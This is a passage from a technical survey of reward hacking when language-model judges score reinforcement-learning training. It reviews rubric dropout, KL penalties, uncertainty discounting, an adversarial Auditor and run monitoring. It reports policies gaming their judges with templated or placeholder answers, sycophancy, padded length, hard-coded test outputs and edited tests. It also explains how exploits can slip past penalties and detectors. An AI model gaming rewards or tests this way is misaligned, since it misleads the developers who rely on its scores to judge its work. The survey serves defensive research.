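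Other differences could matter too. Meta's policies trained for up to 1,200 steps, on a broad mix of requests, with a gold judge from a different model family. The creative writing runs ended after about 460 steps, so the answer-only judges might have led to a larger decline with more training. GRPO-only reasoning judges may also be easier to exploit, which would explain their poor results in both studies without relying on resemblance, but not why answer-only judges did so much better in one study than in the other.

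### Separating the explanations

A direct test would start with two gold judges, one that reasons and one that only answers, trained from the same base model on the same votes. Both would label the same pairs. For each set of labels, researchers would train both answer-only and reasoning judges, using imitation for some of each kind and GRPO for the others. This would separate the effects of answer format and training method, which changed together in the creative writing study. They would then train several policies with each judge, have both gold judges rate every policy, and ask people to compare the stories.

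| Explanation | Answer-only gold judge favours | Reasoning gold judge favours | Readers favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance raises the rating | Policies from answer-only judges | Policies from judges that imitated its reasoning | Neither consistently |
| Answering directly works better for stories | Policies from answer-only judges | Policies from answer-only judges | Policies from answer-only judges |
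| GRPO makes judges easier to exploit | Policies from imitation-trained judges | Policies from imitation-trained judges | Policies from imitation-trained judges |

If more than one explanation is partly right, the results would fall between these rows. An easier first step would be to have a reasoning gold judge rate the stories that the existing policies have written. Raychev and colleagues used a reasoning model as the reference in a side experiment on general questions, but the judges there had no special training, so the experiment does not test the reversal.

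They also propose a check that needs no new policies, which is to compare the gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B on human stories and on stories from early and late in a policy's training. If the two agreed more on the late stories than on the human ones, the gold judge would probably be reverting to its original preferences as the policy changed. Only readers could then judge whether those preferences still matched good writing.

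## Limits placed on the training run: rubric dropout, penalties and monitoring

Most of the repairs described so far change the judge, by training it on better examples or adding a second model to check its reasons. A developer can instead change how training uses the judge's scores. For example, training can ignore part of each rubric, penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, or discount scores that look unreliable.

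### Scoring on part of the rubric

A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. In *Rubric Dropout*, an August 2026 study led by researchers at Scale AI, the medical rubrics average about 30 criteria. Some are specific to the question, such as the age at which an elbow injury is most common. Others, such as being well organised, recur across many prompts. A policy that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary may meet the organisation criterion wherever it appears, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

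The study's method makes such a trick earn reward less reliably. At each training step, the program leaves a new random part of the rubric out of the reward, always keeping at least three criteria. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. Tests always use the full rubric.

Suppose one answer leads its group because a template satisfies a single criterion with a weight of 4. Another answer leads by the same amount because it satisfies four content criteria with a weight of 1 each. If the program drops each criterion half the time, both answers lead by 2 on average. But the template gets no credit in half of the steps, while the content gets none in only one step in 16. For a dropout fraction f, the variance of an answer's lead is:

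variance = f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²

Here w is a criterion's weight and δ is the answer's result on that criterion minus the group's average. If δ is 1, the variance is 4 for the template and 1 for the content. The researchers suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of shortcuts more than it slows broad improvement, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Dropout does not remove the incentive to exploit the rubric. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a standard definition in which a proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is truly better. Dropout only rescales the worse policy's average lead, at least before GRPO standardises the rewards, so a hackable rubric remains hackable. An exploit that persuades the judge to pass every criterion at once is also unaffected, because it works on whatever criteria remain.

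### The medical and science runs

The researchers trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The gold judge costs about 20 times as much per token, so the researchers did not use it for the training reward.

In the medical run without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

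The table compares the best gold score without dropout with the average gold scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy and subject | Best score, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, about 30% | Late average, about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4B, medical | 27.9% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
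| 8B, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8-billion-parameter science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In every row, the policy without dropout was better at its peak than either dropout policy was later on. Taking the best of many noisy measurements somewhat overstates the peak, but the differences on science are too large for that to explain. A developer who could use the gold judge would therefore have gained more by stopping early than by using dropout, which is most useful when the developer cannot tell when to stop.

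At step 600, the gold judge passed 53.4% of the criteria for the science policy trained with 50% dropout and 46.0% for the one trained without dropout. The training judge's scores did not show this improvement, with pass rates of 88.3% with dropout and 89.5% without it. The improvement was largest on criteria that required analysis, such as comparisons and limitations.

On the medical questions, the researchers tried dropout rates from 20% to 60% with the largest policy. Rates up to 50% gave late averages at or above the undefended run's, while 60% gave one half a point below it. They also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most, but this gave a late average of 27.0%, which was worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

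The medical gains from dropout are small enough to be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, which had shown the largest medical gain in the table. The first run averaged 26.2% and the second 23.1%, about the same as the 23.2% without dropout. The science gains, of up to seven points, are more convincing.

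Dropping single criteria also leaves near-duplicates in place. If three criteria test for the same thing and the program drops each half the time, it removes all three only one time in eight. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of subject and policy size. The 2.8-point gain comes from the repeated medical setting, where they compared the later runs. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2% against 25.1% for block dropout.

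These results all come from training policies, but not against a reasoning judge. GPT-4o mini marked the whole rubric in one call, and the study does not mention it writing reasons. Meta's policies also overoptimised against a judge with rubrics, but those rubrics stayed fixed.

### Where a KL penalty gives way

Results for the KL penalty have been mixed. At Meta, Liu and colleagues found that policies overoptimised at every penalty weight they tried. In creative writing, the weakest penalty gave the highest gold ratings. A simple calculation shows how a penalty can block an exploit completely at one setting and do almost nothing at a slightly lower one.

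*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a formula for the policy that best balances the reward r against a penalty with coefficient β:

optimal probability of answer y = starting probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that it applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or a correctness check.

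Suppose the starting model produces an exploit once in a million answers, and the judge scores the exploit 1 and every other answer 0.4. Under the optimal policy, the odds of the exploit against all other answers are 0.000001 × e^(0.6/β). The odds are even when β = 0.6/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.043.

| β | e^(0.6/β) | Share of answers that use the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 163,000 | 14% |
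| 0.043 | 1.15 million | 53% |
| 0.04 | 3.3 million | 77% |
| 0.02 | 11 trillion | 99.99999% |

At β = 0.1 the exploit is 400 times more common than at the start but still rare, and at β = 0.02 the policy uses it almost every time. The threshold is β = 0.043, where the penalty for always giving a one-in-a-million answer (roughly 14 nats, multiplied by β) equals the 0.6 points the exploit gains.

A more common exploit needs a stronger penalty. If the starting model produces it once in a hundred attempts, it takes over once β falls below 0.13. The formula also treats good and bad answers alike. A correct proof that the starting model would write once in a million attempts has the same threshold as an equally rare exploit, so a penalty strong enough to block the exploit also blocks the proof.

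GRPO does not follow this calculation exactly because it rescales the rewards but not β, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. If one of eight answers is the exploit, the rescaling increases the gap from 0.6 to about 3. *Multi-Reward Hacking* describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the mean, which would leave the gap at 0.6.

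The formula describes where training would end up if the model could try every answer. A starting model that writes eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts has only about an 8% chance of producing a one-in-a-million exploit even once. The example therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not explain any particular run.

A KL penalty helped in at least one experiment with a language model as judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. Without a penalty, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, because the policy had learned to add excess brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. So did a penalty on the gradient, which measures how strongly the reward pushes the policy to change,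 and the gradient penalty gave better final accuracy. One possible reason for the difference from Meta's result is that strings of stray brackets are very unlikely under the starting model, so they incur a large KL penalty, while a fluent exploit may incur a much smaller one. The judge was a small general-purpose model that had not learned to reason at length.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

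*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail in another way. It treats the reward as true quality plus an error, and considers how often the starting model's answers have very large errors. Such errors become rare very quickly as their size increases if the distribution is light-tailed, like the normal distribution, but more slowly than any exponential curve if it is heavy-tailed.

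With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can raise its average reward while hardly changing. Suppose one answer in a billion scores 1,000 by mistake. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about one point to the average reward, and the KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.013 nats. If one answer in 10^18 scores a million, raising its frequency to one in a million also adds a point, and the divergence is only 0.00003 nats. Under heavy tails, there is always a more extreme answer that gives the same gain with less divergence, so the average reward can grow without limit while almost all the policy's answers, and so its true quality, stay the same.

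Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice. They think answers with large errors may also tend to be bad, which may explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline.

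The scores of two scalar reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were mostly consistent with light tails. A further test searched for text that the larger model would score as highly as possible. If 1% of answers used the best string found, KL divergence would rise by more than 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. A better search might find a string that exploits the reward model more effectively, and the experiments did not include training a policy or testing a judge that reasons.

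Judges usually give scores on a fixed scale, which rules out this kind of failure. On a scale from 0 to 9, no answer can gain more than 9 points, so raising the average by one point requires changing at least one answer in nine. Someone reading a sample of answers would probably notice an exploit that common.

A fixed scale does not prevent ordinary exploits, and the example with the million-to-one answer used scores between 0 and 1. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions using a formula that counted citations, legal terms and words. They capped each count and used a KL penalty with β at 0.02. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions still fell from 50% to 7.2%. Answers grew until they reached the length limit, and only 11% still contained the required yes-or-no line. This reward came from a formula, so the result shows only that capped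 scores and a KL penalty are not enough in general. Capping can also do harm, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a trading agent that ignores huge losses because its reward treats them like moderate ones.

### Discounting scores that vary

Another approach is to reduce the reward when several judgments of the same answer disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the general form:

adjusted score = score − λ × uncertainty

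A larger λ penalises uncertain answers more. The study used the adjusted score to choose the best of several answers, not to train a policy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained policies with ten scalar reward models and a version of PPO that accounts for their disagreement. These policies earned less variable rewards than those trained with ordinary PPO, but that does not show they were less prone to hacking.

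A developer with a reasoning judge could sample several rationales for one answer and use the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. Suppose an honest answer gets scores of 7, 7, 8 and 6, and an exploit gets 9, 9, 9 and 3. The exploit has the higher average, 7.5 to 7. Subtracting λ times the standard deviation, with λ at 0.5, puts the honest answer ahead, at about 6.6 to 6.2.

But the policy can respond by making the exploit more reliable. If the exploit scores 9 under all four rationales, the scores have no spread and the adjusted score is also 9. This improvement raises the score by 2.8 points with the penalty, compared with 1.5 without it. The penalty therefore makes half-successful exploits less attractive but strengthens the incentive to perfect them. It would not lower the score of an exploit that succeeds under every rationale.

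Neither of these studies trained a policy against a reasoning judge. In *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), a judge's own uncertainty determines whether it writes out its reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 79.2% on RM-Bench, but the tests used fixed answers. Using several separate judges has a further problem, since Kohli found that nine judges were only about as useful as two independent ones.

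### Training a detector against an attacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a detector against a policy that learns to evade it. The detector, called the Auditor, uses the activations of a fixed reward model to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. The policy, called the Hacker, is rewarded for high scores from the reward model and high estimates from the Auditor. Training alternates between the two. The text classifier in the self-blind-spot study was not trained against an opponent.

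In the second stage, the Hacker is no longer needed. An ordinary policy trains on this reward, where A is the Auditor's estimate:

reward = reward model's score × A^γ

In a test where the reward model scored genuine answers and exploits almost equally, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average rating of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ at 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one rated 0.21 keeps about 4%.

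Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of hacking: giving up correct answers when a user disagrees (sycophancy), writing longer answers, and cheating on programming tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or changing the tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
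| PPO, no defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The KL penalty and the ensemble both reduced hacking but made the policy less helpful. The Auditor reduced hacking further with almost no loss of helpfulness. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, so its success cannot be due only to the extra attack data.

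The Auditor stays fixed while the second policy trains. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor has already faced a more determined opponent in the Hacker, but over a longer run the policy might still find an exploit the Hacker missed. Auditors also transferred poorly between cheating in code and the other two problems, with AUROC scores of 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An Auditor may therefore miss a kind of exploit that its Hacker never tried.

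These experiments trained policies only against scalar reward models. Applying the method to a reasoning judge would require access to the judge's activations, which depend on its rationale as well as the answer, so the Auditor might rate the same answer differently when the rationale changes.

### Watching the run

The Chinese company MiniMax monitored its generative reward model (GenRM) while training the policy for its reasoning model *MiniMax-M1* (2025). For open-ended requests, the GenRM compared each response with a reference answer and gave it a score of −1, 0 or 1. MiniMax found that it scored longer responses higher whether or not their reasoning was better. Before training the policy, the company tried to correct this bias with more varied data, adversarial examples and changes to the GenRM's architecture, but these fixes often failed once training began.

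They therefore tracked whether responses were getting longer without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. When this happened, they immediately recalibrated the GenRM. They also clipped and normalised the rewards to limit the effect of extreme values.

This evidence comes from a large working system, with a generative judge and a policy in training, but it is hard to evaluate. The MiniMax report does not explain what recalibration involved or whether the GenRM wrote out reasons, and gives no figures for a run without monitoring. The report's most useful finding may be that the earlier fixes failed, because this suggests that a judge can pass its tests on fixed answers and still reward length during training.

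A length alarm catches only exploits that change length in the expected direction. The policy that answered with little more than "Thought Process:" wrote fewer than 30 tokens, so an alarm for growing responses would have missed it. Sahoo and Shenk tracked the correlation between the training reward and correctness over a moving window, a check that requires an answer key. The correlation stayed near zero throughout, which showed that the rising reward did not reflect better answers.

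Monitoring the gradient can help detect reward hacking without an answer key. In the school mathematics experiment, the gradient grew when hacking began. However, the researchers warn that the gradient could be misleading with some proxies.

Such alarms are hard to test because nobody knows exactly when hacking starts in an ordinary run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and treats hacking as growth in the average bias. The researchers planted known biases in a judge so they could see when the policy began to exploit them.

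For open-ended work, the most direct check is to have a gold judge grade the policy at regular intervals, as *Rubric Dropout* did. A developer can recognise a peak in the gold score only after the score has fallen, so the training program has to save earlier versions of the policy. In the medical run, the developer would have gone back to about step 240. In Meta's run with a reasoning judge, the gold score was still rising after the policy had learned to refuse, so a rule of stopping when the score falls would have let training continue.
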